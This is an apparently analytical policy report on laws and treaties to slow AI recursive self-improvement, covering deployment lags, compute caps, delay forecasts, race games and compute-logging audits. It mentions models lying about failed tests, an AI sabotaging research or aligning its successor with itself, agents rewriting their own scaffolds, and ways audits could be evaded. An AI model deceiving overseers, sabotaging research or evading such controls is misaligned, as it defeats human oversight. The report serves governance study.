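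Under SB 27, the engineer would probably break the lag, because the model would be doing frontier AI research inside the company. But chips multiply matrices to answer customers as well as to train models. If the engineer works on the customer service team, the purpose is to cut the cost of answering them, and the training team can copy the code later. The restriction on outputs should stop the copying if the improvement is material. A saving of 1%, like AlphaEvolve's, may not seem material, but many such savings would add up, so a regulator would need to decide whether to count them separately or together.

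Under Amodei's wording, a developer might instead claim that the engineer improved efficiency and that only the later decision to train for longer improved capabilities. Faster code lets a company train the same model for less money, or get a better model by spending the savings on more training. The draft treaty avoids this dispute by restricting research on efficiency as well.

### Case 2: filtering the training data

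The model might instead help clean the next model's training data. It could write a short program that removes duplicate pages, or read every page itself and decide which to keep.

Amodei considers code for filtering data a mundane use of AI, but it could still break his rule, because cleaner data make a better model and the rule as worded has no exception for mundane work. Anthropic would also have to decide during its 14 days whether to allow such uses. If it exempted mundane tasks, it would exempt many of the small contributions that together make research faster.

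SB 27's restriction on what the model "generates" clearly covers the filtering program, but less clearly covers a long list of decisions to keep or delete pages that people wrote. In the experiments on logit-linear selection, a teacher model passed on a bias just by choosing among existing data, so a strict firewall should treat such decisions as outputs.

Filtering can also be a safety measure. A developer may want to remove instructions for making biological weapons from the data, and SB 27 would presumably allow this as safety work. The same pass could also remove badly written pages, and the developer would have no reason to filter for the two separately. To keep the exemption narrow, a rule could allow the new model to mark only dangerous pages and leave judgements of quality to an older model.

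### Case 3: safety research

SB 27 and Amodei's rule both seem to allow a researcher to ask the model how to stop its successor from lying about failed tests. SB 27 expressly lets a developer run the model for safety and security, and Amodei's rule covers only work that enhances capabilities.

The method might also make the successor better at its job, since a coding agent that admits a test has failed can go on to fix the bug. Under SB 27, the researcher was allowed to run the model, but the result may still be an output that materially improves frontier training. If the restriction on outputs takes priority, the company could have to wait until the lag ends to use the method. If the safety exemption takes priority, the company has a reason to describe as much research as possible as safety work. Requiring companies to devote a minimum share of computing power to safety would strengthen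 that reason.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a rule that avoids judging anyone's purpose. A developer would have to devote perhaps 25% of its computing power to safety and publish all the code and outputs from that work, with limited exceptions. A company that wants to stay ahead would have less reason to use this share to make its models more capable, because its rivals would get the results. But any capability gains that did come out of the work would reach every laboratory at once, and publishing some security research would reveal weaknesses to attackers.

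### Case 4: a model that rewrites its scaffold

An agent running on the new model often loses track of long tasks, so it writes itself a better memory system without changing its weights.

An agent that improves its own memory system has improved itself, which the Beijing statement allows only with human approval and assistance. SB 27 is less clear. The lag already forbids using the agent for frontier research, but it allows the developer to serve customers, for example by having the agent help plan a wedding. The developer might then give the improved memory system to its research agents after the lag ends.

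A larger gap is that a new scaffold does not start a new lag, since only a change to the weights does that. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its benchmark score with frozen weights. A developer could wait out the lag and then improve the scaffold for a year, until its research agent was far more capable than the one evaluators had tested.

A gain in capability triggers Amodei's rule, so the rule could cover such an improvement if "model" includes the scaffold. Engineers normally use "model" for the weights and architecture alone, so his rule would have to define it more broadly. A legislature could fix either text by starting a new wait whenever an agent's scores on AI research tasks rose by more than a set amount, whatever the cause. Someone would then have to test the agents regularly, not only when a company announces a new model.

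### Case 5: customers' conversations as training data

Suppose customers use the new model during the waiting period, and the company keeps a million of their conversations a day, then trains its next model on them.

The conversations came from serving customers, which SB 27 and Amodei's proposal both allow, but training on them is a different use. Amodei's rule bars a model from enhancing its successors' capabilities, and training them on good examples of its work would do that. A company might argue that the model only helped customers and that the company did the enhancing. Accepting this argument would defeat the rule's purpose, because it would apply to nearly any output that a person reused.

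SB 27 refers to improving architectures and training processes. A new set of conversations may improve the model without changing the training process. A court could decide that the choice of data is part of the process, but the legislature could avoid the dispute by adding the words "training data".

A rule that applies only during the waiting period would delay the feedback without preventing it, because the company could store the conversations and train on them the day the wait ends. After a 14-day wait it would have 14 million conversations and would have lost almost no time, since preparing the training run might take longer than that anyway. It could also use any chip code or research ideas produced during the wait. A rule could instead stop outputs from ever reaching a successor, but the company would then have to know where every piece of its data came from.

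### The case for a graded line

AI assistance ranges from correcting a variable name to designing a new training method. A graded rule can treat these differently and become stricter as models improve. Microsoft has called for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, according to Newsweek. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson tries to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and to identify which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

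A graded rule also preserves more of the uses people want from AI. Under SB 27, a hospital could use a new model on the day of its release, and safety researchers could study it. Companies may be more willing to accept such a law. Amodei rejects a pause but supports waiting periods, and Mowshowitz lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed the California bills. A legal limit could also help companies that want to slow down but fear losing to rivals. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument at the bill's launch, telling reporters that developers skip basic safety practices because none is willing to fall behind.

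The regulator can also correct mistakes without waiting for another law. If a 60-day lag turned out to be useless, the Office of Emergency Services could lengthen it. But this works only if the office knows what is happening inside the companies, and SB 27 would not require independent verification until late 2028.

### The case for a flat ban

A flat ban would apply in full from the start, and no one would have to decide whether a 1% saving is material or whether an honesty technique is also a capabilities technique. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and he endorses SB 27, though he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier. If it is that close, there may not be time to start with a weak rule and adjust it every quarter.

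But even a flat ban on "self-improvement" would leave people arguing over whether the word covers each of the five cases, with prison or the closure of a company possibly at stake. Companies would have a strong incentive to choose the narrowest definition, and cautious engineers might stop using AI even for harmless work.

A ban on a visible activity would be the simplest to apply. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a temporary pause in which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers. An inspector would not need to know why an engineer had started a training run, because every training run would be illegal. However, the pause would stop the training of safer models as well as more capable ones. Lifland and colleagues see it as a stopgap, and their next step would reserve perhaps 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety work,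 leaving 5% for everything else.

That version is graded, but it is close to a ban in practice and depends much less on judging people's purposes. SB 27's compute cap works similarly, and its lag could too if legislators based it on facts that leave a record, such as which model ran, when, for which team, and where its output went. The lag would still need some judgement about safety work, but those judgements would matter less if the law required an older model whenever a task's purpose was in doubt, since the developer would lose only the difference between the two models.

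## Estimates of how much time a restriction buys

SB 27 leaves blank the length of its deployment lag and the size of its compute cap. To set them, legislators need to know how long a given lag or cap would delay more capable AI. Nobody has run a frontier laboratory under such a rule for long enough to measure the effect, so the estimates all come from models. The estimates differ mostly in how much research progress is attributed to AI and how much to computing power.

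### A toy model of a waiting period

A very simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how a wait slows a feedback loop. Suppose that AI does all of a company's research, so capability, x, rises at a speed proportional to the capability of the model in use:

x′(t) = r x(t)

Capability then grows exponentially at the rate r. If researchers may use only models that are at least T years old, the equation becomes

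x′(t) = r x(t − T)

Growth settles into an exponential again, but at a lower rate, g. Substituting x = e^(gt) gives

g = r e^(−gT)

| Wait | Slow loop (r = 2 a year) | Fast loop (r = 12 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0; doubles in 127 days | 12; doubles in 21 days |
| 14 days | 1.9; 136 days | 8.6; 29 days |
| Quarter of a year | 1.4; 180 days | 4.2; 60 days |
| Nine months | 1.0; 261 days | 2.2; 113 days |

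A wait slows a fast loop proportionally more than a slow one. A three-month wait cuts the slow loop's growth rate by 30% and the fast loop's by 65%, because a three-month-old model is 70% as capable as the newest one in the slow loop but only 35% as capable in the fast loop.

Measured in days, though, the same wait delays the slow loop more, adding 53 days to each doubling compared with 39 in the fast loop. In this model, a wait adds at most about 70% of its length to each doubling, so the total delay depends mainly on how many doublings separate today's models from the ones people are worried about.

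The toy model leaves out human researchers, computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It also assumes that a slightly better AI model appears every day, whereas companies finish new models at intervals.

### What the AI Futures Project projects

The AI Futures Project uses a much larger simulation and measures the delay to two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company has when it would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate nearly all white-collar work.

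| Restriction | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks to SAR, 4 weeks to TED-AI |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months to SAR, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

The first three figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. The fourth is a rough estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Larsen and Dean published quickly and are not very confident in any detail of their proposal.

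By these figures, a wait delays SAR by roughly its own length and TED-AI by nearly twice its length. This is close to Gould and Bostock's estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. Postponing a training run delays progress far less because research continues in the meantime, so a run that starts six weeks late uses methods that have had six more weeks of improvement. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay from postponing a run.

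The simulation borrows its approach from the economics of growth. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces it to earlier models that divided AI research into tasks, estimated how many of them AI could automate, and converted the resulting effort into better software. The current version has a loop of four steps:

1. More computing power and better training methods produce a more capable AI.
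2. The AI takes over coding, and improves in "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments.
3. Research effort equals research taste multiplied by the number of experiments the company can run.
4. That effort improves the training methods, which makes the next AI more capable.

The last step follows the equation

S′ = S^(1−β) × research effort

where S is the efficiency of the training software and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. A waiting period makes the company use an AI with worse taste. A compute cap reduces the number of experiments and the size of training runs.

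Several of the inputs are educated guesses. For example, the forecasters polled AI researchers on how much extra experiments help. They originally estimated when AI would automate coding from the length of the coding tasks it could complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what task length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, but this relies on the kind of staff estimates that METR has criticised.

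### Waiting periods compared with compute caps

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (LessWrong, 2026), elifland and romeo compare compute caps with deployment lags and with freezes, which bar any model above a fixed capability level from doing AI research. They rate caps as similarly good or slightly better, but say they could easily change their minds.

A cap slows research from its first day because it prevents experiments that would otherwise have run. A lag does little at first, when a slightly older model is nearly as good, but it slows progress more as the loop speeds up. Because the two act at different times, elifland and romeo would combine them if politics allowed, and otherwise push for whichever is more feasible.

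A lag also has a safety benefit that estimates of delay don't include. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a lag of perhaps nine months, partly because it postpones the point at which an AI could sabotage research or align the next model with itself. The newest model, which is the most likely to manage this, would not be working on its successor.

How much a cap slows progress depends on how much it reduces the computing power used for research. Larsen and Dean's example company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, so a 15% cap would reduce that share by a factor of 4.3. They count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer.

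A modified version of the AI Futures Model gives an estimate for a deeper cut. If a company had a tenth of the computing power for experiments, AI researchers and training, progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Immediately after the cut it would be ten times slower, since the company would be training at a tenth of the speed. It would then recover somewhat, as better methods made each training operation count for more. For a cut by a factor k, the slowdown works out as

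slowdown = k^((α + β) / (1 + β))

where α measures how strongly research effort depends on computing power. Suppose that a tenfold cut reduces research effort 2.5 times, which makes α about 0.4. If new ideas never got harder to find (β = 0), progress would also be 2.5 times slower. If they got harder extremely fast, it would be the full ten times slower. A β of 1.7 gives six.

With the same illustrative values, a 4.3-fold cut in computing power makes progress about three times slower. If the remaining research would otherwise have taken six months, it would take 18. That one-year delay matches Larsen and Dean's estimate, but only loosely, because the formula holds computing power constant after the cut, whereas a percentage cap lets research grow along with the company.

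Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers another reason to prefer caps. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Accounting for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI itself caused less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. If he is right, keeping the newest model away from researchers would slow progress less than Lifland projects, and capping their computing power would slow it more. But the two causes are hard to separate, because the extra computing power was worth buying partly because AI could use it.

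A cap also frees computing power for other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) built an economic model of a laboratory that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. He assumed that safety research reduces the later risk of catastrophe, and asked whether the chips for it should come from capabilities research or from customers. In one case, the risk is 75% if the laboratory goes at full speed, and 51% if it takes chips from customers early on without delaying capabilities. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

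Gan's result depends on chips used for safety research improving safety about as much as he assumes, and his regulator also has to respect deadlines for new capabilities. The result is still a good reason not to judge a restriction only by the months it adds. A year's delay with no additional safety research might be worth less than no delay with a much larger safety budget.

### When computing power is the bottleneck

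A waiting period does nothing if AI researchers are not what limits progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, explore this possibility. Their measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. They assume that better training methods come only from experiments, and that the number of experiments depends on computing power. After a period of adjustment,

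growth rate of training efficiency = (λ / β) × growth rate of experimental computing power

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Since training runs need computing power too, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If one halves, so does the other.

The model has limited empirical support. Within two families of AI models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes, time horizons rose with training compute along roughly straight lines on a logarithmic chart. The lines levelled off slightly at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows around 2028, the model projects that AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time,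 the same milestone would be delayed by seven years.

In this model, a permanent percentage cap shrinks the research budget once, and the budget then grows as fast as before. Suppose the company's computing power multiplies by 2.8 each year, the rate ronbodkin (2026) uses in a forecast in *AI Takeoff*. After a 15% cap, Larsen and Dean's example company would need about 17 months to regain its old research budget, so milestones would eventually come about 17 months late. To keep progress slow for longer, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total.

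Whitfill and colleagues' data end in 2025, and their model fits poorly with METR's later conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Part of the model could still hold on Tadepalli's argument, since computing power for experiments may have grown faster than that for training. Whitfill and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own methods ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that a shortage of computing power would probably not stop such a process until its late stages.

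Past inventions give mixed evidence. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the computing power used to develop 36 pre-training improvements found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the improvements that needed significant resources, the computing power required doubled each year. Barnett still concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better methods.

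A cap would be more effective if new methods helped only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a design saves 10% in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A researcher with a small budget might discard it. Davidson thinks such methods make a runaway loop only slightly less likely, based on his guess about how companies measure progress.

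### Can a company make up the lost time?

A company that has to wait to use its newest model could make up for the delay by adding research staff. If the new model would have made staff 20% more productive than the old one does, hiring 20% more equally good people would make up for the loss. This is feasible for a 14-day wait in a slow loop. With a quarter-year wait in the toy model's fast loop, the company would need nearly three times as much research labour to match the newest model, and the requirement would keep growing exponentially.

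A company would find it harder to make up for a cap on computing power by hiring people. By Tadepalli's formula, a company whose computing power for research fell 4.3-fold would need about 3.3 times as much labour to keep its software improving at the same pace, and its training runs would still be smaller. Hiring helps less in an earlier calibration of the AI Futures Model, where 100 times as many human programmers would only about double research effort. That estimate covers only programmers, though, and a company might gain more from people who choose better experiments.

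AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for progress to catch up rapidly after a limit on training compute. First, the limit must end suddenly, or companies must suddenly evade it. Second, progress must be able to return to roughly where it would have been without the limit.

In the toy model, no unused ideas build up during a waiting period. If a regulator abolishes the quarter-year wait after a year, the fast loop returns to its old growth rate but stays about eight months behind, because nobody did the research that the newer models would have made possible. A real company might recover some of the lost time by applying ideas that its staff had put aside.

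A compute cap is easier to undo. The company still owns the chips, has probably bought more, and has better methods than when the cap began. It could put all its chips into one training run the day the cap ends. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, training efficiency returns to its old path with a half-life measured in months, so a temporary cap would cause little lasting delay. The company would be slower to take chips back from customers who had come to rely on them.

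A regulator could reduce the jump by raising the cap in small steps or by keeping a separate limit on individual training runs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on total research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a limit on individual runs as a backstop. Keeping the limit on individual runs after the cap and tax end would prevent an enormous run, but the company could still resume its experiments at full speed.

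### How much depends on short timelines

The projections come from forecasters who expect very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's findings at Anthropic changed their minds more than anything else. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

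Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their simulation had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's figures imply. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. They do not yet know why the simulation was wrong, and they used the same family of models to project the delays.

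Two of the same forecasters had earlier made the opposite error, overestimating how fast AI would progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario *AI 2027*. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

Other people's timelines for advanced AI vary widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times as long in the forecasts as in OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as in Google's.

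Changing one assumption can move the forecast dates by more than any of the proposed waits would. ronbodkin altered the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves slowly at judging whether a good test result reflects real value, because such judgements are hard to check. TED-AI arrived in February 2029 in this version, and in June 2027 when he let this skill improve as fast as the others.

Later dates would not necessarily make the restrictions less effective. In the toy model, a wait adds slightly more days per doubling when the loop is slow. But if the loop is slow because people still do most of the research, the wait slows progress less, since the newest model matters less. The delay from a percentage cap could grow from about a year to the 17 months in the compute-bottleneck calculation. Those five extra months would nearly double the length of a six-month takeoff but hardly matter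 to a ten-year one.

Short timelines matter more for whether a rule starts in time. SB 27's limits would begin on 1 April 2027, and Kokotajlo's median date for SAR is May 2027. Lifland and colleagues hope that the bill might buy "quite optimistically, a year or so", but worry that it could come too late. A lag that began after SAR would still slow the next stage, when AI does the research and each new model matters most. A cap that began then would be too late to delay SAR itself.

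## Enforcing restrictions across companies and countries

The delay estimates assume that every leading developer obeys the rule. A developer that secretly ignored a compute cap while its rivals complied would gain on them every week. Its willingness to cheat would depend partly on how dangerous it thinks self-improvement is and on what it expects the others to do.

### Four versions of the race

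Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. A player that goes ahead gains a benefit of 1, and its rival gains nothing from it. Going ahead also causes expected damage of *r*, which hurts both players equally. If the risks add up, two projects cause expected damage of 2*r*.

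The table gives the payoffs for player A. Player B's are the mirror image.

| Game | Neither goes ahead | Only A goes ahead | Only B goes ahead | Both go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, *r* = 1/4 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Risks add up, *r* = 3/4 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Risks add up, *r* = 3/2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Risks do not add up, *r* = 3/2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

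When *r* is 1/4, A does better by going ahead whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go ahead and each gets 0.5. If both held back, each would get 0, so neither has any reason to sign a treaty. A government that believes the risk is this low will reject a firewall however good the inspections are.

At 3/4 the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player still gains 0.25 by going ahead, whatever the other does, but both end up with −0.5 when they could have had 0. A treaty would help both, but each would be tempted to break it unless the expected penalty for cheating were more than 0.25. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty itself must be more than 0.5.

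At 3/2, going ahead does a player more harm than good, even if that player is acting alone. In principle, convincing evidence that the risk is this high would therefore be enough without a treaty.

If the risks add up, the Prisoner's Dilemma occurs only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Two governments whose risk estimates differ modestly could therefore disagree about whether they need a treaty, even if they agree on everything else.

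The last game assumes that the risks have a common cause, so either every such project ends in disaster or none does, and a second project adds no danger. If B holds back, A should too, since 0 is better than −0.5. If B goes ahead, A should also go ahead, since −0.5 is better than −1.5. It is therefore stable for both to hold back or for both to go ahead, though both players prefer that nobody goes ahead. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between this model and the first.

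Conitzer compares AI companies to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is as flammable as they fear, a candle in either apartment would burn the whole place down. A tenant whose neighbour already lights candles gains nothing by going without. It would be strange for the tenants to start lighting candles in such a house, but they could drift into it if they had always lit tiny, harmless ones and the shops now sold only large ones. AI companies may similarly be going ahead out of habit, because doing so was much less dangerous until now.

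A treaty for this game needs to provide reassurance more than punishment. Suppose A thinks B will go ahead with probability *p*. A loses an average of 1.5*p* by holding back and 0.5 by going ahead, whatever B does, so A should hold back only if *p* is below one third. This condition is hard to meet with several rivals. If A has five rivals and each is 90% likely to comply, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead, so A goes ahead too. If inspections raise each rival's likelihood of complying to 95%, that chance falls to 23% and A holds back.

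These games assume that both players face the same risk and agree on its size, but a company that puts *r* at 1/4 will go ahead even if its rival puts it at 3/2. They also give each player a single button to press, while real companies make many small decisions, though Conitzer points out that people could create a sharp decision by defining a clear red line.

A treaty would also have to specify when the restrictions end. Conitzer took part in a working group on this at an October 2026 event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group listed conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement, ranging from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems. Another condition was that the resulting AI must not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the participants were imagining fundamentally different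 scenarios.

### A language model from one prompt

Conitzer also tested how far an ordinary user can get. He asked an AI to train the largest language model it could, from scratch, in the environment it was running in, and gave no real detail about how to do it. The AI trained a small language model without further help. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many, apparently with some success. The new model was still far less capable than the AI that built it.

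The AI only carried out known steps, so this is weak evidence that it could design its own successor. But it does show that people no longer need expertise to try. A regulator could not watch every user who might type such a prompt, but it doesn't have to as long as training a very capable model requires far more computing power than an ordinary user gets. This is the main reason enforcement proposals focus on chips. However, Conitzer warns that a few important algorithmic improvements might be enough for an AI to train a model more capable than itself.

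### How outputs cross between companies

A firewall inside one company cannot control what happens to the outputs the company sells. Under SB 27's waiting period, for example, a developer could immediately serve a new model to customers, including a rival. The rival could then train its own model on the answers and gain some of the new model's ability without discovering the methods behind it. Meanwhile, the developer's own researchers would still be using an older model, so the rule would slow the leading developer while its rivals caught up.

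A regulator could apply the waiting period to distilled models too, but only within its own jurisdiction. The developer could look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. Removing the most useful answers would not fully solve the problem, because models in the subliminal learning experiments passed on traits through unrelated text, though usually only weakly when the base models differed.

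Downloadable weights are harder to control than a model's answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own chips, and the developer has no record of what they do with it. If a company published a new model's weights on the first day of a 90-day wait, its competitors could use the model for research immediately, while its own staff had to wait until the end. A rule could prevent this by delaying publication until the wait is over, though nobody can recall weights that are already public.

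Theft has the same effect without the developer's consent. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead over China "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy secret training methods. He cites a 2024 report by the think tank RAND as evidence that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state and would probably need help to do so. Lifland and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that a purely domestic restriction would slow China as well, because if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

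Customers can also do the forbidden research themselves. Suppose a university team uses a new model during its waiting period to find a better training method and publishes it. The developer's researchers read the paper and use the method to train the next model. The developer has not used the new model for research, but the model's output has still contributed to its successor. Forbidding developers to read public papers would be absurd, so the alternative is to stop customers from using the model for AI research. Anthropic tried to do this with hidden safeguards for Fable 5, but researchers' anger made it retreat.

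A paid arrangement is easier to regulate. If a developer hires a contractor to run experiments with the new model and buys the results, a rule can treat the contractor's work as the developer's own. The boundary is less clear when an independent start-up does the work and later sells its discoveries or is bought by the developer. Conitzer names four start-ups that already specialise in this kind of work: Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. A law that applies only above a high spending threshold might not cover such firms, even if their results end up in the largest models.

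### Logging what the chips do

Verifying almost any of these rules requires knowing what a company's chips are doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that this applies even to rules that don't mention computing power, such as a delay on internal use. A company could break nearly any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

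Larsen and Dean describe how the disclosures would work.

1. The company logs every workload, with the chip-hours it used.
2. It classifies the workloads, using both AI and people, and adds up the hours in each category.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor verifies them.

For a training experiment, the log would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. It would also link to any agent that started the experiment and to any jobs or agents that the experiment started. When someone uses a model, inside or outside the company, the log would record the account, the model and the number of tokens. It would also include the transcript, unless the company has promised not to retain it.

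These entries would also have a field headed "Feeds into training?". This is the most useful part of the log for a firewall, because it records where an output goes as well as who requested it. Larsen and Dean count customers' conversations as feeding into training if the company trains on them directly or on paraphrases of them.

Suppose an engineer asks a new model to speed up training code, and the model starts three test runs. The entry would identify the model and link to the runs. An auditor who knew when the company last changed the model's weights could check whether the waiting period had ended. Larsen and Dean say their scheme could verify deployment lags as well as compute caps.

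The broad definition of capabilities research, which includes generating and filtering training data, avoids many arguments about an engineer's purpose. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. They care less about the exact line than about making sure that no exempt category can produce large gains in capability.

The example company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 2% to serve customers whose conversations it trains on, for a total of 66%. After a slowdown, that total falls to 20%, and 51% of its computing power goes to serving customers.

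Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of projects classified as unrelated to capabilities, perhaps 30 of them, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing power in that group went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If the share were a fiftieth, a single sample would include a mislabelled project 45% of the time, but six samples over three months would include at least one 97% of the time. These figures assume that a reader would recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

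### Where the accounts could be wrong

Larsen and Dean do not think the basic scheme is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong incentive to evade it. They estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown, but nobody has yet run such a system at a frontier company under a binding cap.

If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing power, it matters a lot under a tight cap. A company reporting 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%. By the earlier formula for compute cuts, progress would then be about 2.4 times slower instead of about three times slower.

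The most basic error is an incomplete log. A company may use chips that belong to someone else, and Larsen and Dean list outside computing power among the problems that worry them most. An auditor therefore needs an independent count of the chips a company owns or rents, in addition to the company's records. The auditor also needs to check chips reported as idle, which make up 7% of the example company's total, nearly half of what a 15% cap would allow for research.

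Work may be logged in the wrong category even if the log is complete and nobody lies. For example, a team will tend to describe its projects as safety research if doing so gets it more chips. Using AI to classify the work makes it possible to review millions of entries, but people have to be willing to overrule the AI. Conitzer doubts that people would resist a superhuman AI's arguments when experienced judges already tend to defer to simple software that scores defendants' risk.

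Executives may also deceive the auditor, or staff may deceive the executives. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires companies to publish, then move them as soon as possible to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial reports. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully, because they would not want to sign a false statement.

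Some customers pay for a service that keeps no transcripts, so an auditor can see from the log how many tokens they used but not what they asked. Requiring transcripts from everyone would make the audit stronger, but hospitals and law firms with good reasons for confidentiality would lose it.

Logs cannot record what a researcher learns from an AI's output. If an engineer reads an answer about wedding planning and gets an idea for a better training method, the log will correctly show that the answer was not used in training. But the experiments that test the idea will appear as capabilities research and count towards the compute cap. The cap can therefore limit how quickly a company exploits such ideas, even though nobody can trace them. A waiting period cannot, because enforcing it requires knowing which model an idea came from.

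### Counting chips across borders

Foreign companies are harder to inspect than domestic ones, so governments have relied more on controlling the supply of chips. The United States is well placed to do this. Parrack estimates that it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

Export limits on chips do not stop a company from renting them in a data centre abroad, so a government that wants to restrict a rival's computing power must also control remote access.

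Chip controls limit how much computing power a country has, but not how it uses that power. A Chinese company with half as many chips could still use all of them for self-improvement, so the controls are not a firewall. They can, however, give one country a lead that makes a slowdown less frightening.

Inspectors also cannot yet verify how chips in another country are used without being very intrusive. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, explains that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again for permitted work, so governments would have much less to lose by signing.

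*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an AI inspector that would examine code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the site is obeying the rules. The AI could stay on the site, whereas a human inspector could leave with commercial or military secrets. The paper calls the idea speculative. Both countries would have to trust the inspector, which is difficult if one of them built it.

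### Can the leader afford to slow down?

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, assumes that slowing down would make AI safer. He argues that the United States could probably slow down without losing to China, because its real advantage is a lead of several years in computing power rather than a lead of a few months in research.

By his estimate, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, so the American laboratory's research might be about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore use enough of its computing power to match its rival's pace and use the rest for safety and security.

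The United States could also run more AI. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9. If each country uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left for everything else and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack thinks this would give the United States a large advantage in the economy and defence even if the two countries' models were equally good.

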